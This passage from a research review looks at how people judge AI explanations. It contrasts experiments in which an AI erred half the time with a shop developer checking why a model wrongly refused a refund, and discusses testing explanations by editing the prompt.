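Kim and colleagues, Bo and colleagues (on the logic questions) and Palod and colleagues all made the AI wrong half the time. This makes it easier to measure changes in how often people accept wrong answers, but it probably exaggerates how much those changes would affect overall accuracy with today's stronger models. Rare errors can still matter most, for example if wrongly refusing a refund makes a shop lose a customer, while rejecting a correct decision takes a minute of an employee's time. That shop should worry more about employees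 accepting wrong decisions than about overall accuracy.

### How far this applies to developers

The participants in these experiments had to decide whether an answer was right, but the shop's developer already knows that the refusal was wrong and has to decide whether an explanation of its cause is right. None of these experiments measured how often people accept right and wrong explanations of a model's behavior.

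The developer can also test the explanation by editing the prompt and counting refusals again, which gives some protection against an explanation that is persuasive but false. The participants usually could not test explanations this way.

This protection works only if the developer runs the test. Few of the developers in Liang and colleagues' study seem to have run a prompt repeatedly, and most participants in the Theta experiment never clicked a link. Explanations also made those participants less likely to want to ask another question. A developer who reads a fluent account of the refusal may likewise stop looking too early, though no experiment has tested this.

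Testing an explanation is also less reliable when the prompt has redundant rules. If the developer deletes only the rule named in the explanation, the output may change little, and the developer could reject an explanation that was correct but incomplete.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, make a similar distinction between users and developers. They object to explaining opaque models after the fact to win users' trust, and want qualified experts to verify the outputs instead. But they accept that the tools used for such explanations can be useful for debugging. For the shop, this would mean giving its employee the facts needed to check each decision, and leaving the model's explanation of its output to the developer, who can test it.
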